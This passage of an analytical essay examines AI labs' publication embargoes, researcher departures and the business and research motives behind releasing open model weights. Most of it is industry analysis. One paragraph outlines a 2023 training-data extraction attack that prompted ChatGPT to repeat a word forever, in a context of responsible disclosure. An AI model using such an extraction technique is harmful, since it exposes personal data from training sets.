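OpenAI has had a different kind of dispute, over findings that might look bad to the public. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

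The team's reporting line gave it reason to worry. Its head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Under Chatterji, the team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may well be true, but readers would trust it more if they knew the team could also publish an estimate of lost jobs.

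OpenAI answered that its economists still publish rigorous analysis useful for policy. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. That is a reasonable goal, but it does not explain why a company would withhold a finding about a problem, since governments and other researchers could also look for solutions if they knew about the problem.

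WIRED relied on four unnamed people, and nobody has shown which findings OpenAI held back. The team did publish some substantial work, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. Because they have careers elsewhere, they may find it easier to object if the company interferes, although they still depend on it for access.

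Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder version of the same complaint when he left in 2024. He said the company was now so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not easily publish on everything he cared about. Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of hiding bad news, but review by several departments can have much the same effect as censorship because each may object to something different.

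### Did the embargo drive people out of DeepMind?

DeepMind is the best test of whether researchers leave when a lab restricts publication. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for every one who left.

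Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But the ratio of hires to departures can fall without anyone becoming more likely to leave. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 5% of them a year and hires 600, it has 50 departures and a ratio of 12. If it later has 3,000 researchers, still loses 5% a year and hires only 300, it has 150 departures and a ratio of two.

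The 2023 figure may also be unusually high. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that April, at the start of the quarter. If Zeki counted Google Brain staff as new hires, the merger alone would have made the ratio jump. Dean had already told Google's researchers to hold back their work two months before the merger, so part of the tightening came before the high figure.

Several events in 2026 still suggest a real problem. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June, and Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure. In August, Dean and three other senior researchers left to start a company, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab.

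Current and former staff gave Nolan many other explanations. Meta and Microsoft were offering large cash sums, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer pre-IPO shares. Morale was low because Google was behind in the AI race. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that employees were in revolt over the company's defence work. Researchers were also short of Google's own AI chips, which the company was selling to competitors such as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

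Specialists in large language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained in robotics and machine learning for science. The embargo could explain this pattern, since it applied to generative AI, but so could rival offers, since language model specialists are the people competitors most want.

The embargo is a weaker explanation for departures from the AlphaFold 2 team. Zeki found that 13 of the 2021 paper's 29 authors had left, but that is about 11% a year over five years, which is not obviously high for such a famous team. They were also as much biologists and protein specialists as language model researchers. In the year before July 2026, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects, including Gemini, and losing the work they had joined to do may have mattered more than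 a delay in publishing it.

Many of these causes come from the same decision to put Gemini first. Teams working on Gemini products get more computing power, Google delays papers that would help Gemini's competitors, and researchers with other interests end up building products. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. Such a person might mention the embargo when leaving, but would probably have left even if Google had lifted the embargo and changed nothing else.

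A better test would compare researchers within DeepMind before and after the rules changed. If the embargo itself drives people out, departures should have risen more among those whose papers it delayed than among colleagues with similar skills, pay and access to chips. Only DeepMind has the records to check this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let people publish

Where DeepMind's researchers went is the strongest evidence against the embargo being the main cause. The table combines Zeki's figures with Strauss and colleagues' earlier count of generative AI papers.

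| Company | Hires per departure | Share of recent DeepMind leavers who went there | Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | – | 969, including the rest of Google |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 21% | 64 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 14% | 64 |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 25% | 62 |

Google published about 15 times as many papers as any of the others and has the worst ratio. This does not mean publishing drives people away. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has been growing by about 152% a year, so it hires many people and has few long-serving staff to lose. But 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to three companies that are hardly more open, and one of them, Meta, had recently tightened its own rules.

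Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published its rules for approving papers, so their practices have to be inferred from their general statements and output. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It publishes a good deal on safety and on how models work internally. OpenAI publishes safety reports and selected research but keeps secret how it builds its main models, as it did with GPT-4.

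A researcher who studies how to detect deception in models may therefore be able to publish more at Anthropic than one who improves Gemini's training can at DeepMind. A training researcher could expect secrecy at any of these companies, and so might choose the one that offers the best equity and the most chips. This would explain why DeepMind's embargo could greatly annoy its researchers without causing them to leave for a more open employer.

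Researchers' expectations when they join probably matter too. Anthropic can hire people like those Sauermann and Roach found who would give up publishing for no extra pay, and people who insist on publishing can choose not to join. DeepMind spent a decade hiring people who cared about publishing, then restricted it after they had joined.

LeCun's warning that secretive companies struggle to hire good scientists may hold for a company that forbids its scientists to say anything, as Apple did before 2016. But a lab that pays extremely well and lets some of its staff publish some of their work seems to have little trouble hiring.

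### New labs that promise openness

Some start-ups do recruit researchers by promising to publish. On its home page, AMI Labs promises to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source", directly above an invitation to apply for jobs. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, said it would often publish papers and code.

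A new company gains a lot from promising to publish. It has no famous model to attract people and may not be able to match Meta's salaries. Published work can show investors and recruits that it is making progress years before it has anything to sell. It also has less to lose by publishing, because it has no lead to protect.

AMI has begun to keep its promise. French Tech Journal's page tracking the company describes LpWorldModel, research that tests whether a world model works better when most of the values in its internal picture of a scene are zero. The company is much less open about its business. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even the partners and suppliers of world model start-ups, including AMI, sometimes do not know exactly what the start-ups are working on, perhaps because competitors could copy their plans. This roughly matches what LeCun said companies should do,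 which is to keep science open and applications private.

It is uncertain whether AMI will keep its pledge to publish once it has a profitable product. OpenAI made a similar promise when it started in 2015, saying it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. Less than eight years later, it would not reveal the size of GPT-4. VKTR observes that AMI's pledge will be tested too. Researchers who join for the openness might ask for a contractual right to publish, such as a right to release basic research after a fixed delay, because they cannot enforce a statement on the company's home page.

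### How to tell caution from competition

A company that wants to keep a paper from competitors can usually find a safety reason as well, since most advances in AI could help somebody do harm. Its motives are hard to observe, but the restrictions that would improve safety often differ from those that would protect a competitive lead.

If safety is the real reason, the restriction should depend on what a reader could do with the paper. A company would hold back a method for breaking into computer networks even if it had no commercial value, and would publish an embarrassing test result that no attacker could use. It would also show the withheld material to some outsiders, such as a government institute or the people who could fix the problem. It would lift the restriction once the danger had passed, whether or not it still had a competitive lead.

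In 2023, a team that included several DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including personal details. The team told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. The delay gave the company time to respond, and the researchers still released the paper publicly and received credit for it.

DeepMind places a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, whether they are dangerous or merely useful to OpenAI. A delay helps safety only if somebody uses the time to prepare, and nobody can prepare for a paper they have not heard of. The embargo makes more sense as a head start for Gemini, and Hassabis himself blamed commercial pressure.

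DeepMind also reportedly held back research that made Gemini look worse than competing models. Safety is a poor explanation, because a low test score gives an attacker almost nothing. Customers choosing between models would want to know about it. If a paper revealed a specific way around Gemini's safeguards, DeepMind could reasonably delay it until engineers had fixed the flaw, but not block it for good.

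DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities, which a company interested only in beating OpenAI would have been glad to publish. According to ITdaily, DeepMind worried about seeming hostile. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which OpenAI's researchers would look for flaws in Gemini. That would be a commercial reason, but one that protects the company's reputation rather than its technical lead.

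DeepMind disputes this account. According to *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the *Financial Times* story on joshuaberkowitz.us, the company says it publishes research on vulnerabilities through responsible disclosure. The 2023 paper supports that answer, but DeepMind could still have made an exception for the paper on OpenAI's flaws. Knowing whether the researchers had told OpenAI about the flaws, and whether OpenAI had fixed them, would largely settle the question.

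Caution more clearly fails to justify OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish its economists' findings, because nobody can use an estimate of job losses as a weapon. If OpenAI believed that its products would soon put many people out of work, caution would be a reason to publish early, so that governments had time to respond.

The evidence on why OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 is mixed. Details of the training method could have helped a hostile government, and OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh safety and competition against scientific openness, as one would expect from a company that took safety seriously. But OpenAI also withheld the details of how it built the model, including its size, which would have been of great interest to competitors but little use to a spammer who could not afford to train a model that large.

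Anthropic's reason for not publishing capabilities research is the hardest to test. If the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, Anthropic should keep its discoveries from the other leading labs, which are also its competitors, so it would keep the same secrets whether its motive was safety or profit. Its willingness to accept restrictions that cost it money could distinguish the two motives. Anthropic accepted such a restriction in 2026 when it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model at hacking, to a small group of partners, although the publicity may have made up for some of the lost revenue.

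In November 2026, Yann LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the dangers of open models since GPT-2 in order to stay in control, according to Faisal (2026) in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models. LeCun was responding to Amodei's 2023 testimony, which warned that a company cannot monitor or take back weights once it has released them. That warning is true whatever Amodei's motives were, and LeCun also has an interest in the argument, because he chairs a company that uses its openness to attract recruits.

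Companies could make their reasons for delaying papers easier to judge without revealing secrets. When a reviewer delays a paper, the company could record whether the reason is safety, competition or reputation, and set a date to reconsider the delay. It could then publish yearly totals for each reason and let an outside evaluator read a sample of the papers held for safety. A lab that mostly delays papers for commercial reasons would have to admit it, but researchers considering a job there would know this before they joined.

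## Why companies give away model weights: research credit against business reasons

Companies that keep their best training methods secret still give some of their models away. On October 12, 2026, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and offered them only through its own services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it let anyone download the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of an older model. The researchers behind all three models presumably wanted credit, so that wish alone can't explain why Meta released the weights of only one.

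### What each explanation predicts

A company that releases weights because its researchers want credit is likely to also publish a paper with named authors, the training code and as much of the data as the law allows, since these help other people build on the work and cite it. Its researchers will probably be keenest to release their best model, which would attract the most attention. A company that releases weights to make money is likely to choose a licence that protects its business, keep the data from competitors and stop releasing weights when the market changes.

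The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, fits the first description. It has published the full training data for its OLMo models, which helps outsiders study why some rare pieces of text make a model fail. An Ai2 developer said that one such study led to research that improved the institute's own models.

These signs are imperfect because copyright can stop researchers from sharing data even when they want to, and a company that wants publicity for commercial reasons may also publish a paper.

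### What developers say

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from 14 open language model projects, including the Ai2 developer, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They found six of the interviewees by starting with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. This search turned up no community projects, so they picked the projects of the other 11 from their own knowledge of the field.

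Companies ran only four of the 14 projects: Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM, a project at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and the Thai model Typhoon from SCB 10X, a bank's innovation arm. Those running the other projects included research institutes, volunteer groups and the National Library of Norway. One of the four researchers who ran the study works for Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models.

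The interviewee from Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, described the clearest career motive, saying that openness helps academics advance because it leads other people to use and cite their work. An interviewee from the BigScience Workshop, a large volunteer collaboration, said that labs also release models to win recognition and influence opinion about who is ahead.

Several projects had scientific motives. EleutherAI, BigScience and the German-led OpenGPT-X set out to make open versions of OpenAI's early GPT models. A team at Ant Group wanted to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 and share everything needed to repeat the work, because DeepSeek had released the weights without the datasets or the training software.

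The interviewee from Meta gave a commercial reason for spreading Llama, saying the company wanted it in other companies' products, from phones and augmented reality glasses to medical devices. An interviewee at SCB 10X said that if a company keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is". The interviewee from Ant Group said that companies contribute to open projects partly to become famous.

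The study does not rank these motives, and because it included only one person from Meta, it can't show how much researchers influenced the company's decisions. People may also prefer to tell an interviewer that they care about science. But the answers show that the two explanations overlap. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, said open releases helped it recruit talented people who might otherwise have gone to industry. A company could release weights for the same reason, and that would be a business decision that works only because researchers value openness.

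### How free weights can make money

A company can benefit from a free model if outsiders improve it. They write software to run it on different machines, adapt it to new tasks and report its faults, and the company can use what they learn in its own products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared this to a flywheel because Llama would improve as more people used it. An interviewee from Meta told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and uploaded about 60,000 adapted versions. Llama's licence helped Meta keep some control by requiring developers to keep the Llama name in adapted models and the largest users to ask for separate permission.

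Free weights can also force rivals to lower their prices. Suppose a business would gain $100,000 a year from the best paid model and $80,000 from the best free one, so it would pay at most $20,000 a year for the paid model. If Meta then released a free model worth $95,000 a year to that business, the most a rival could charge would fall to $5,000. The release would cost Meta little as long as it earned its money from advertising. But by 2026 Meta was also selling access to its own models, so a free model that was too good could have hurt those sales.

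Zuckerberg also defends openness by arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. This argument is compatible with Meta's business interests, since a release that weakens OpenAI's hold on the market would also help Meta.

Newcomers may give away weights to find users. Customers have little reason to pay an unknown company for a model slightly worse than a famous competitor's, but they may try it if it's free and they can run it on their own computers. If they like it, the company can sell them hosting, support or a better version.

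Government policy can give companies another reason to release model weights. In an essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that the United States should help American open models become the best in the world rather than restrict foreign ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to reduce the disadvantages American developers face, including in access to training data. Meta would benefit from such a policy even if the country did not. People in smaller economies make a related argument. An interviewee from Fraunhofer IAIS, the German institute that leads OpenGPT-X, said that Europe has no AI companies of comparable size and needs shared models for its firms to grow quickly.

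### An economic model of the decision

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, worked out when a company that cares only about profit would give its model away. (GPT here also stands for general-purpose technology, something useful in many industries.) In the model, many products could use AI, some more easily than others. Each product earns:

profit = fit × (model quality × computing power)^α − cost of computing − licence fee

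Fit is how well AI suits the product. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each improvement in quality or computing power adds less than the one before.

One large technology company owns some of these products and has a language model that is better than the best free one. In each period it either opens the model for good or keeps it closed a while longer. If it opens the model, everyone uses it and everyone's work improves it:

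next quality = current quality + ψ × own computing + φ × outsiders' computing

The numbers ψ and φ measure how efficiently the company and the outsiders turn computing into better models. If the company keeps the model closed, it loses the last term but can charge other firms a licence fee. Firms that don't want to pay will use the free model instead, and their work will improve it.

Whether a company should release its model's weights depends partly on its lead over the best free model. As a simplified example, suppose its model scores 103 and the best free model scores 100. Over the next year, the company's own work can add 2 points to its model, and outsiders can add up to 4 points to whichever model they use. If the company opens its model, it could reach 109. If it doesn't, its model will score 105 and the free one could reach 104, leaving the company almost nothing to charge for. But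 if the company's model starts at 120, it will still be at least 18 points ahead after a year of staying closed. Opening it would again add up to 4 points, but the company would lose far more in fees.

Habibi proves that if opening a model and keeping it closed are equally profitable at some lead, the company should open the model when its lead is smaller and keep it closed when its lead is larger. Companies that own a moderate share of the products that use AI have the most reason to open their models. A company with few products gains little from a better model and would rather collect fees. If a company owns nearly all the products, outsiders can add little to what it does itself.

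Habibi's patent data suggest that even the largest companies are in the middle. IBM had filed the most patent applications related to generating language, but they covered only a quarter of the technical categories found in all companies' applications of this kind. Meta's covered 11%.

In the model, a strong open-source community helps a company with a small lead but hurts one that is far ahead. A company far ahead might therefore lobby for limits on open models, even if it has no concern about safety.

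Habibi's model has two important gaps. It treats opening as permanent, but a company can open one version and keep the next one closed. The company can then use what outsiders learned from the free version without giving up future fees, which makes an occasional release more attractive than the model implies. Habibi also deliberately leaves out the motives of individual researchers, so the model shows that profit could be enough to explain open releases but can't rule out a role for credit.

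Habibi tested the prediction about a company's lead on 86 language models, using their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge marked out of 100. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. This counts against research credit as the main cause, since researchers would presumably gain most from releasing the strongest models. But stronger models may also be more dangerous, so safety concerns could produce the same pattern.

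For-profit developers were about 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a model. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as open as the non-profits. Habibi attributes this to their many products. But all three had large research labs that regularly published, so researchers' expectations could explain some of the difference.

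### LLaMA's effect on outside research

The economic model assumes that outsiders will do useful work on an open model. Habibi checked this by examining GitHub activity after Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The study followed about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, excluding Meta's staff, and compared them with about 4,800 people who had worked on 20 popular projects unrelated to AI.

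The language model researchers became less active in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks before levelling off. Compared with the other group, it increased by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. These percentages average each person's change from their own earlier level, so someone who went from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200% rise. The increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

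LLaMA may not have caused all of this increase. Interest in language models was growing quickly after ChatGPT, and activity had already begun to rise before LLaMA's release. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi ended the count before that date, the increase was smaller but still clear. The study had no data on who used LLaMA, either with Meta's approval or after the leak.

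When Habibi counted only changes to public code, the increase was mainly among academics. These changes are useful to Meta because its engineers can read public code. But academics who build on LLaMA also write papers that cite it, which helps the researchers who made the model. We can't infer from the size of the effect whether Meta meant to help the company or those researchers.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

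Meta's policy changes are more informative. In 2024, when Meta was releasing the weights of each new Llama model, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a good future with AI. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his claim that America's advantage is "decentralized and open innovation".

The next year, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data had included answers to the tests used to judge it. Meta reorganised its AI work, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta also offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks (Fortune, 2025).

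In April 2026, the reorganised lab introduced its first model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta also withheld the model's architecture and code but hoped to open later versions.

Meta changed course again on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer, a set of models trained using the larger Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes that they came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. However, Meta did not share everything used to make them, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Meta also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

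Meta kept that promise in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. By then it also had the newer Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the model it gave away was no longer its best. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, but Meta's own licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers, though not all, use the model for free. Meta has put a permissive licence on its small models and a restrictive one on this large model, and it has not released the weights of its best models.

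Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) credits the lab as a whole, names no individual researchers, and offers no training data. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the software that came with the weights, which helps people run the model faster and train it further. A company that wanted people to use its model would share this kind of software.

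Outside analysts gave commercial explanations for the August reversal. Constellation Research cited the rising cost of running AI and businesses' desire for control over their models. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argued that Chinese developers had taken a large share of downloads on Hugging Face while Llama stalled, and that Meta decided wide distribution was worth more than control. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. None of them had inside evidence of how Meta decided, but their explanations fit the timing.

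Meta's lab released its first closed model in April 2026 and returned to open releases in August. Research credit does not explain this timing well, since the lab's researchers had as much to gain from an open release in either month. Staffing may partly explain the closed release, because people who accept very large pay packages may not insist on publishing, but it does not easily explain why the same lab then returned to openness.

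Safety doesn't explain the reversal well either. Zuckerberg cited risks in 2025, yet Meta describes Muse Spark Open, the model it opened the next year, as the most capable American open-weight model so far. Meta did give the model extra safety training and said it had met the thresholds for release. Zuckerberg has also promised that an independent board will approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Safety review could still stop a release that Meta wanted for business reasons.

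### DeepSeek and recruitment

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made the strongest case that openness is a way to reward and attract researchers. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's knowledge and culture. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing papers and sharing models. He called openness more a matter of culture than of commerce, saying that engineers feel a great sense of achievement when others follow their work and that openness makes a company more attractive to talented people.

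Liang could hold this view more easily than most chief executives because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research. He also made a commercial argument. When asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, he said no, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more at that stage.

DeepSeek's behaviour partly supports Liang's account. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets even competitors build products on the model, and published a paper with named authors that later appeared in *Nature*. In February 2025 it also released some of the software it uses to train and run models efficiently. It did not release the full training data, which made it much less open than Ai2, but this doesn't disprove Liang's account because authors can get plenty of credit without sharing data.

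### Kimi, Qwen and Ergo

Moonshot, another Chinese company, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

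Neither research credit nor profit obviously explains why a company would make its model score worse. Removing the material from the training data makes sense as a precaution for open weights, because users who strip out a model's safeguards still have to teach it what it never learned. Moonshot may also have had a business reason to look careful, since American politicians were discussing limits on foreign models.

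In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model it said rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). Alibaba has released the weights of many other Qwen models but kept earlier Max models closed too, so the launch continued its policy of selling its best models and giving away some others.

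Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a free model, beat Ergo on two other coding tests, so Amazon could not have charged much for Ergo. But Amazon also rents out computers, and it can earn money when customers run Ergo on them. It can earn money the same way from other companies' open models, such as Muse Spark Open, which its cloud service also offers.

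### How the cases compare

| Case | Signs of research credit | Signs of business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | Papers with named authors | Meta's own licence; no training code or data; closed successor |
| Meta's Muse models | Few | Best models closed; large open model under a restrictive licence; policy reversed within months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Paper with named authors; permissive licence; founder's stated reasons | Full training data withheld |
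| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unclear | Product launched 12 days before the weights |
| Qwen4-Max | None in the decision on weights | Flagship closed, other models open |
| Ergo | Unclear | Promoted as a cheap American alternative |

Business strategy fits more of these cases, but that is weak evidence because anyone can think of a commercial reason to open a model or to keep it closed. Habibi's economic model is a better test because it predicts which models a company will open. Its predictions match several of these cases. Alibaba and Meta kept their strongest models closed, while Amazon gave away one that was behind the best free alternative. Meta's claim for Muse Spark Open covers only American models, which suggests that a foreign open model was already as good or better.

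The Chinese start-ups are harder to explain. DeepSeek and Moonshot have few products of their own, so in Habibi's model they should prefer to sell access, especially when they are ahead. Yet DeepSeek released R1's weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one index in early December (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Their leads over other open models may have been too small to charge for. Foreign customers may also hesitate to send private data to a company in China, and open weights let them run the model themselves.

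Companies may also release weights to recruit researchers, and of the possible reasons, this one depends most on researchers' wish for credit. Liang gave this reason for DeepSeek's openness, but nobody has shown how many researchers joined the company because of that openness, or whether they would leave if it closed its next model.
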